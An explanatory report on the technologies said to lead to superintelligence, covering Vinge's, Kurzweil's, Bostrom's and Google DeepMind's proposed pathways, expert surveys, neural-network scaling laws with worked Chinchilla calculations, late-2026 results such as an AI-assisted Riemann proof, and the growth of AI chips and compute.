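# Technologies Said to Lead to Superintelligence, and How Realistic They Are

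## What is superintelligence, and which technologies are said to lead to it?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Superintelligence remains hypothetical. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each outperforms people in only one domain.

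There is less agreement on how far a system would have to surpass people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished a weak form of superintelligence from a strong one. The weak form is a mind of human quality running very fast. The strong form is harder to describe, so Vinge used an analogy in which a dog's mind runs at enormous speed for a thousand years and perhaps never arrives at one human insight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sets a concrete and very high standard. It reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in about a tenth of the time.

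Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold than superintelligence, is an AI system about as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks. Such a system could keep a firm's accounts and learn to draft its contracts about as well as an ordinary employee. The AI systems of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. As examples of what these systems have done, Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But they don't consider current models general enough to be AGI, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

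An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which intelligent systems build more intelligent systems at a rising pace. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. If the first redesign took a year, the second might take six months.

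A singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological growth, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast to predict or control. Authors use the word loosely. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, applied it to the ordinary acceleration of technology, while Vinge tied it to the arrival of superhuman minds. In mathematics, the kind of singularity relevant to growth is stricter and means that a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. For example, if an economy doubled in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, it would have to double infinitely many times before year twenty. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions in any finite system would bend this growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reached infinity, and that people commonly use "singularity" for any very rapid take-off, whether or not it involves a mathematical singularity.

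Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputers at the time performed about 10^14, two orders of magnitude fewer. Training sets a model's internal numbers from data, and inference is running the finished model. A company may train a chatbot for months on a vast body of text, while inference happens every time somebody types a question.

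### From many technologies to one

In his paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might come about. Computers might become "awake" and surpass people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity. The interfaces between people and computers might grow so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge thought the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and he based his forecast mainly on the steady progress of that hardware.

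Of the four technologies, Vinge suspected that networks and interfaces, which he grouped together as "Intelligence Amplification", offered a much easier route to superintelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that nature has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on people should be easier than working out what people are and then building a machine that replicates all of it. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

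The inventor Ray Kurzweil listed three technologies: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he explained that by "robotics" he mainly meant artificial intelligence "in all its variations", which he thought the most profound of the three revolutions. He expected genetics to defeat disease and lengthen life, but he thought biology could never match what engineers would eventually build. Nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, had more to do with intelligence, and a good part of the case for it rested on what it could do for AI. Robots the size of blood cells would connect neurons to computers and scan living brains from the inside. The scans would show programmers how the brain works, and molecular circuits would supply the computing power.

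Bostrom's book set out five paths. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online series that summarised the book in 2014, lists them as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, engineers would have to scan the brain, turn the images into a working model, and find hardware that can run it. The biological path ranges from better nutrition to genetic techniques, such as selecting embryos over many rounds within a single human generation. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. On the networks and organisations path, groups of people could become collectively much smarter through better communication, incentives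 and ways of pooling what they know.

Bostrom rated some of the five paths above others. In the diagrams of *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, only AI and brain emulation lead to full superintelligence. Biological enhancement might produce a weak form by itself, and it also advances work on AI and emulation, as do networks and organisations. Bostrom explained in The Conversation in 2014 that smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science, so enhancing people would lead machines to overtake them sooner. *SRG 4*, the reading group's next instalment, reports that he thought brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence at all.

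Vinge and Bostrom both took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one would succeed. This reason is stronger if the routes can fail separately. For illustration, if each of five routes had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works would be about 67% if they were independent, but only 20% if they all depended on overcoming the same obstacle. Three of Vinge's four routes depended on hardware, and a commenter on *SRG 4* complained that Bostrom's paths are few and not independent.

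The Google DeepMind list of 2026 consists of AI and nothing else. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways, which may run at the same time:

- scaling, meaning more compute, larger models and more data;
- paradigm shifts, meaning new algorithms or designs that break with today's way of building models;
- collectives, in which great numbers of AI agents working together achieve what no single one could;
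- recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more.

This list includes parts of the older ones. The collectives are Bostrom's networks and organisations with programs in place of people, and recursive self-improvement drives Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil and Bostrom saw brain emulation and nanotechnology as possible steps towards superintelligence, but *From AGI to ASI* lists uploading human brains and rearranging matter with nanobots among the things that even a superintelligence might be unable to do.

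But the list narrowed partly because the question changed. Vinge and Bostrom asked how superhuman intelligence might arise. Genewein and colleagues exclude predictions about general robotics and ask what could happen after AGI exists, which assumes that AI arrives first. Their list is therefore weak evidence against brain implants or emulation. It is better evidence that attention has shifted to AI, now that many of the largest AI organisations treat AGI as a concrete target for the next decade.

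### What researchers chose in 2012 and 2013

A survey from shortly before Bostrom's book offers a wider range of opinion than a handful of authors can. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a short online questionnaire to four groups. Replies came from 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 of 111 participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks, 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. In total, 170 of 549 people replied.

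Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked.

| Approach | Share of respondents choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from the study of the brain | 42.0% |
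| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI that has a body) | 34.9% |
| A method that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Some other method that a researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems built on formal logic | 21.3% |
| The theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| None, now or ever | 17.8% |
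| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The survey suggests that asking experts won't settle which technologies will lead to superintelligence, since no approach won a majority. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, came fourth, and only about four in ten respondents selected them. Nearly a third expected a major contribution from something nobody had yet thought of.

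The groups gave similar answers except on whole brain emulation, which was selected by 46% of the AGI conference group and none of the most-cited authors. The AGI group was also the largest and accounted for roughly two-thirds of the votes for emulation, so the overall figure of 29% mostly reflects who answered. Who answered may also have skewed the rest of the table, since about 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents were more sceptical, but three answers are too few to show much.

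The survey was also limited in subject matter. Müller and Bostrom called the options "an eclectic mix" and attached little significance to which ones they included. They asked the question partly to make respondents think about what machine intelligence involves before guessing at dates. Quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces were not on the list, so the results don't show what experts thought of them. The question also concerned human-level AI, not superintelligence. Respondents separately estimated how likely it was that, if human-level machines existed, machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within thirty years. The median answer was 75% overall, but 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most-cited authors.

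### Four roles and three tests

The survey's list, like most lists of this kind, mixes technologies that play different roles and are not rivals, so it makes little sense to ask whether neural networks or faster hardware will contribute more. A technology can play one of four roles. The core method is the thing that becomes intelligent, as a neural network might. An input is a resource that the core method uses, such as chips, data or electricity. A complement is something an intelligent system acts through, such as a robot. An alternative route is a different way to reach superintelligence, such as enhancing human brains instead of building intelligent machines.

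The same technology can have more than one role. Brain scanning belongs to an alternative route if the aim is to copy a whole brain. But Bostrom expected that this work would probably contribute to AI with elements borrowed from biology well before anyone managed a good copy, and scanning would then be an input to the core method. Brain-computer interfaces might increase human intelligence, or they might just give people a faster way to operate an AI system. A claim that some technology "leads to superintelligence" is hard to assess without knowing which role the claimant has in mind.

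Once a technology's role is clear, the claim that it leads to superintelligence can be tested with three questions. The first is whether there is a mechanism by which the technology leads to higher capability. Faster chips provide more calculation per dollar, which allows a larger training run, and a larger run may produce a better model. Anyone who claims that a computer network could "wake up" would have to explain how connecting computers would make that happen.

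A technology may have a believable mechanism and still contribute very little, so it matters whether anyone has measured its effect. Of the four pathways in *From AGI to ASI*, only scaling has a history of data from which forecasters can extrapolate.

A technology's importance also depends on whether it could matter before other routes make it irrelevant. Timing is most important for the alternative routes, because they are competing with AI. A child born after embryo selection needs twenty years or more to become a working scientist, while Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows about tenfold every year. A slow route could rest on sound biology and still finish too late to matter, although it would be much more important if AI progress stalled for a few decades.

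## How do neural networks turn computing power and data into ability?

All the leading AI systems of 2026 are based on neural networks, whose main inputs are compute and data. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its basic unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Many units side by side form a layer, and each layer passes its results to the next. Training adjusts the weights, which are also called parameters. Companies publish few details about the size of their newest models, but Chinchilla, a language model that Google DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers.

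### Training a large model

A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, starts with random weights and is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If it gave "Paris" a 20% chance, the loss is 1.61. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero.

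A procedure called gradient descent reduces this error. For each weight, the training program calculates how quickly the loss would rise if the weight increased, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a weight is 0.500, the loss rises at a rate of 0.8 per unit of weight, and the step size is 0.01. The new weight is 0.500 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.492. Each step changes little, but the program adjusts all the weights together after each batch of a few million tokens, and it did this more than half a million times when training Chinchilla.

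Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its distinctive part is attention, a step that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of later ones. Inside the network, each token is a long list of numbers (8,192 of them in Chinchilla). Take the word "she" in "Maria put the book on the shelf because she". Attention works as follows:

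1. From each token's list, the network computes three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help with this token, the key describes what information the token can offer, and the value is that information.
2. The network multiplies the query for "she" by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. After some rescaling, the sum is a score for how well the two match.
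3. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If "Maria", "book" and "shelf" were the only candidates and scored 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%.
4. It mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the list for "she", which now contains a good deal about Maria.

The network learns this matching in training, when gradient descent sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values along with all the others. Chinchilla runs 64 of these attention steps in parallel in every layer, each with its own weights. Earlier designs had to read a passage one token after another, whereas a transformer can train on all the tokens of a passage at once. This suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel, and the transformer also needs less compute than earlier designs to reach a given error. But it has to compare each token with every earlier one,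 so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. The correct answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Prediction produces abilities because many tokens are hard to guess without some skill. A network that can add will predict the token after "37 + 48 =" better than one that can't, so changes that lower the loss tend to build the ability to add. Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Engineers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions and good responses.

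Reinforcement learning trains the model on the results of its own attempts. The model might try a mathematics problem 16 times while a program checks the final answers. If two attempts are right, training makes the tokens in those two more probable and the tokens in the other 14 less probable. The same method works for code that has to pass a set of tests. Nobody needs to supply a worked solution, so the model can arrive at methods that its training text didn't contain. But it gets no useful signal when every attempt fails, and the method is poorly suited to tasks without a reliable checker, such as choosing a company's strategy. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after general pretraining, which often consist of artificial reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully selected data, have started over the last year to use as much compute as pretraining or more.

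More compute also helps after training. A model can work on a hard question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which developers call "reasoning". Each new token takes about two operations per weight, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about a thousand times as much computation as a ten-token answer. The steps help because the model can refer back to its earlier results, much as a person uses scrap paper. A system can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%, but this is useful only if something can pick out the right one.

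OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

For long tasks, developers put the model inside a program called a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness calls the model, carries out the action the model chooses, such as running a piece of code, and returns the result as new input. It repeats this until the task is finished, so a person doesn't have to guide each step.

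### What ten times more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

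- L is the loss, averaged over many tokens.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this error is, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited training data, and B and b play the same roles there.

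Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations. For every weight and every token, the network does one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and about four more operations to calculate how to adjust the weights.

The research group Epoch AI later refitted the constants using data from the original paper's figure. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these numbers, we can calculate what a tenfold increase in compute would have done for Chinchilla. The example below splits the increase evenly, so size and data each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

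| | Chinchilla | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Error from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Error from limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Total loss, including E | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or less than 3%. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and even a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. But the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by a third. A second tenfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.035, and halving the removable error takes about fifty times as much compute. Developers have kept paying for these increases. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has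 grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months.

The even split corrected earlier advice. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that error falls predictably as models grow, and they recommended using most additional compute to train larger models. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. The field followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per weight.

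Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error to two features of Kaplan's experiments. First, Kaplan's team shrank the step size on the same schedule in every training run. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules of their own, and so made extra data look less worthwhile. Second, many of the models had fewer than 100 million weights, and trends among such small models don't carry over exactly to large ones. To test their own recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Google DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task.

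The formula shows why model size and data should grow together. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, because shifting a little compute from size to data would then gain as much as it lost. For Chinchilla, both sides come to about 0.028. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that, as budgets grow, the best ratio of tokens to weights is proportional to compute raised to the power (a − b)/(a + b). This power is close to zero when a and b are nearly equal, so the ratio stays roughly constant, at about 20 tokens per weight.

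Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimate of how many tokens a model should be trained on per weight. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published implied 70 tokens per weight, while their other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their refit also raised E from 1.69 to 1.82, so E is better treated as a fitted estimate than as a known limit on how predictable language is.

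The recipe for dividing compute has proved more reliable than the formula's forecasts of loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula poorly predicted the loss of larger runs from smaller ones, and that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The recipe minimises only the compute used in training, however. Small models take less compute to run, and since long reasoning multiplies the compute needed to run a model, Genewein and colleagues expect model sizes to grow more slowly than compute.

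### From lower error to useful ability

The formula does not directly predict ability. A lower loss usually comes with better performance, but researchers have to test a model to find out how much better it performs and at which tasks.

Chinchilla and Gopher show how loose the connection between error and ability is. On a sample of ordinary web text, Chinchilla's error was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that even this gap might be inflated, because Chinchilla trained on more text and might have seen some of the test passages. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

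Gradual progress can also look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Genewein and colleagues mention research suggesting that at least some apparent leaps in ability are artefacts of this kind, caused by how researchers score the test. But the leap is real for someone who needs the whole task done, and they couldn't have predicted when it would come from the smooth fall in the error rate.

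### What neural networks can do in late 2026

The most striking result so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

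The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

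The network's share of the achievement is harder to judge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. It is also evidence of rapid progress, since Anthropic had reported in August that Claude, when asked to settle the hypothesis, couldn't do so but produced a lesser new result while trying.

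Software projects show that models can carry out long tasks without losing track of the goal. The 500,000-line translation mentioned earlier was of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, said in July 2026 that one engineer supervised Claude through the whole job in 11 days. Genewein and colleagues also list a system that worked autonomously on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The system found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws that would let a user gain forbidden privileges, and drafted patches for them.

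The same systems have clear weaknesses. One is that their work can be too hard for people to follow, as with the Riemann proof. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why.

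Another weakness is how much data networks need. By common estimates, a child hears around a hundred million words by its early teens. Chinchilla, a modest model by today's standards, trained on roughly ten thousand times as much text. Genewein and colleagues add that current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments, where each action changes the situation for the next.

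### Is the present method enough?

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, and 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (Landymore, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, called the vast investments in scaling "misplaced".

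The survey is good evidence of what academics thought in early 2025, but weaker evidence about the technology. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* describes the sample as 67% academic and 19% corporate, so probably few respondents had access to the largest unreleased models. The answers also predate all the results of 2026, and they depend heavily on what respondents took "current approaches" to include. Someone who thought only of larger pretraining runs could answer "very unlikely" and still expect reinforcement learning and reasoning to succeed.

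The specific complaints are more useful than the percentage because they can be tested against results. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the shortcomings that the AAAI report identified, including weak long-term planning, no continual learning, no structured memory of past episodes, and gaps in causal reasoning. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar list that includes planning at several levels, reliability and generalisation, and claims that language models "have made no progress on any of these problems".

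The results of 2026 have made that last claim outdated. A 17-million-line proof requires planning at many levels, and the training text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. The results are less decisive on reliability. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a network that often makes mistakes can still produce a correct proof if it keeps trying. Software tests provide a similar but less strict check. Most work has no such check. A lawyer who drafts a contract, for example, may not learn for years whether a clause was a mistake, so success in mathematics is only indirect evidence that a model could do that job well.

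The new results have the least effect on the objection about continual learning. People keep getting better at a job for months after they start, but a model's weights stay frozen once training ends. Developers can train it further, but training on new material tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For now they work around this by letting the model keep notes and search through documents. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, another forum essay, treats the problem as fundamental. It argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, not a large stock of slowly acquired skills, and that scaling won't turn such a stock into that ability. On this basis it puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

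The essay is right that today's networks learn slowly, but that doesn't justify such extreme confidence. To translate Bun, the model had to handle the quirks of a particular large program, and it did so without changing its weights. If notes and long inputs can supply enough of what a model needs to learn, frozen weights may matter less than they seem to. They would matter most in work that depends on experience nobody has written down.

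Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, makes a related criticism. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that models generalise much worse than people do, and that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because text conveys too little about how the physical world behaves. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn models of the world. Both men accept neural networks but object to how companies train them and on what data. Mathematical proofs make Sutskever's criticism look less damaging, since a model that generalises poorly can evidently still make discoveries, but they hardly affect LeCun's, because a proof doesn't test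 knowledge of physical objects.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept part of the case, describing a "relatively broad consensus" that today's combination of pretraining, fine-tuning and reasoning won't reach human-level AGI. They say it lacks continual learning, nearly unlimited context (the text a model can take into account at once), and robust decision-making in interactive environments. Context is limited partly because attention requires more and more comparisons as the text gets longer. Possible remedies include searchable external memory and newer designs such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to the text's length.

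So the sceptics and the laboratories agree more than the 76% figure suggests. They differ over how hard it will be to supply the missing parts. Genewein and colleagues consider these parts "evolutions" of the current method rather than paradigm shifts. Large teams are already working on them with the biggest models.

Researchers also disagree about whether scale could make up for what is missing. In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton made famous, as "the bitter lesson", the argument that general methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight. If intelligence is largely search through possible models of the world or possible plans, then more compute allows more search and therefore more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues object that brute-force search fails in practically every domain of realistic size, including chess. Progress there came from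 searching better, for example by using a network to estimate how good a position is so that the program can ignore most continuations.

But they also point out that scale could lead to superintelligence even if it stopped making individual models smarter. Once a human-level system exists, more compute could run millions of copies, each much faster than a person. This argument assumes AGI already exists, so it doesn't explain how AI would gain the abilities it still lacks. If those abilities require a paradigm shift, past scaling is a poor guide to when they will arrive, because Genewein and colleagues admit that such shifts are nearly impossible to predict.

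## What do chips, cloud computing and data centres contribute, and can their growth last?

Chips do the calculations needed to train and run AI models, and data centres house, power and connect the chips. More compute predictably lowers a model's error, so it matters how much compute the world can supply and how long that supply can keep growing at its recent pace.

### Why AI needs special chips

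The main processor in a laptop has a few powerful cores that switch quickly between different jobs. An AI chip has thousands of simpler units that all do the same arithmetic at once. This suits neural networks because nearly all their work is multiplication and addition, and most of these calculations don't depend on one another.

The best-known AI chips come from Nvidia and descend from graphics processors, or GPUs. Analysts often count other chips in "H100 equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 from 2022. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 operations, so a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed would have needed about 47 years. Ten thousand of them could finish in under two days if they shared the work perfectly.

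Chips can do arithmetic only as fast as memory supplies the numbers. To write one token for one user, they have to read all of the model's weights from memory. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is too much for one H100, but a pair can hold them and read about 6.7 terabytes a second. Reading the weights therefore takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. This is why AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, an expensive kind that sits beside the processor. Companies also process many users' requests together, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user.

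Large training runs also need fast links between chips. Each chip processes part of a batch, and the chips must combine their results before any can start the next step. Chinchilla's training had more than half a million steps, so a short delay at each one would have left thousands of costly chips idle for much of the run.

Operations per second are therefore an incomplete measure of what hardware can do. Epoch AI built an index that also accounts for memory and links. *Data Insights* reports that by this measure the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

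### Moore's law and the price of calculation

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. This observation, now called Moore's law, describes one industry's progress and isn't a law of nature. It is about the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, so it doesn't directly predict speed or price.

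AI chips have improved partly because they contain more transistors. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives two other reasons, better designs and lower precision. Lower precision means calculating with shorter numbers, and halving their length roughly doubles a chip's speed. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which makes chips roughly four to eight times faster. The numbers can get little or no shorter, so chip designers can't repeat this gain.

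New chips cost more than old ones but do far more calculation per dollar. Nvidia's best chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, six times as much. The later chip did about a hundred times the work, so each dollar bought 17 times as much calculation.

Price-performance, the amount of calculation per second that a dollar of hardware buys, has risen by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Epoch AI got this figure by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Price-performance was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

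Three years of data with one big jump are weak evidence of a trend. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, or grown 32% a year. The 49% figure also relies on the top speeds that manufacturers publish, and real programs run slower. But it leaves out any gain from using shorter numbers, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on.

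### What the cloud adds

Cloud computing means renting computing power in somebody else's data centre and using it over a network. AI companies use it both to train models and to serve finished ones. Training requires thousands of tightly linked chips that work as one machine for weeks or months. Serving a model means answering millions of separate requests, each of which occupies only a few chips for a short time, so the work can be spread across many buildings around the world.

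Running AI models for users is expensive. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says that ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, which is why monthly subscriptions have usage limits. Providers also save compute by sending easy questions to smaller models.

The cloud largely determines which companies can work at the largest scale. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Without a rental market, it would have had to wait for new data centres to be built.

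Access also depends on geography, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

Chips, cloud computing and data centres do not add intelligence by themselves. A model gives the same answers on rented chips as on chips its developer owns, and connecting two data centres helps only when someone uses them to train a better model or run more copies.

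There will probably soon be enough hardware to run the millions of AI copies that Genewein and colleagues imagine. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, each using a frontier model.

### Where the growth has come from

Epoch AI's figures of November 2026 show how quickly each part of the supply is growing.

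| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the calculation each dollar buys. Spending rises by a factor of 3.5 a year and calculation per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which together multiply compute by about 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. Spending explains far more of this growth than better chips do. Over four years, higher spending multiplies compute by 150, while better chips multiply it by only five.

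The close match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods and Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 for the fivefold trend. But with the slower long-run improvement of 32% a year, the product is 4.6, still within that range, and spending accounts for even more of the growth. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending.

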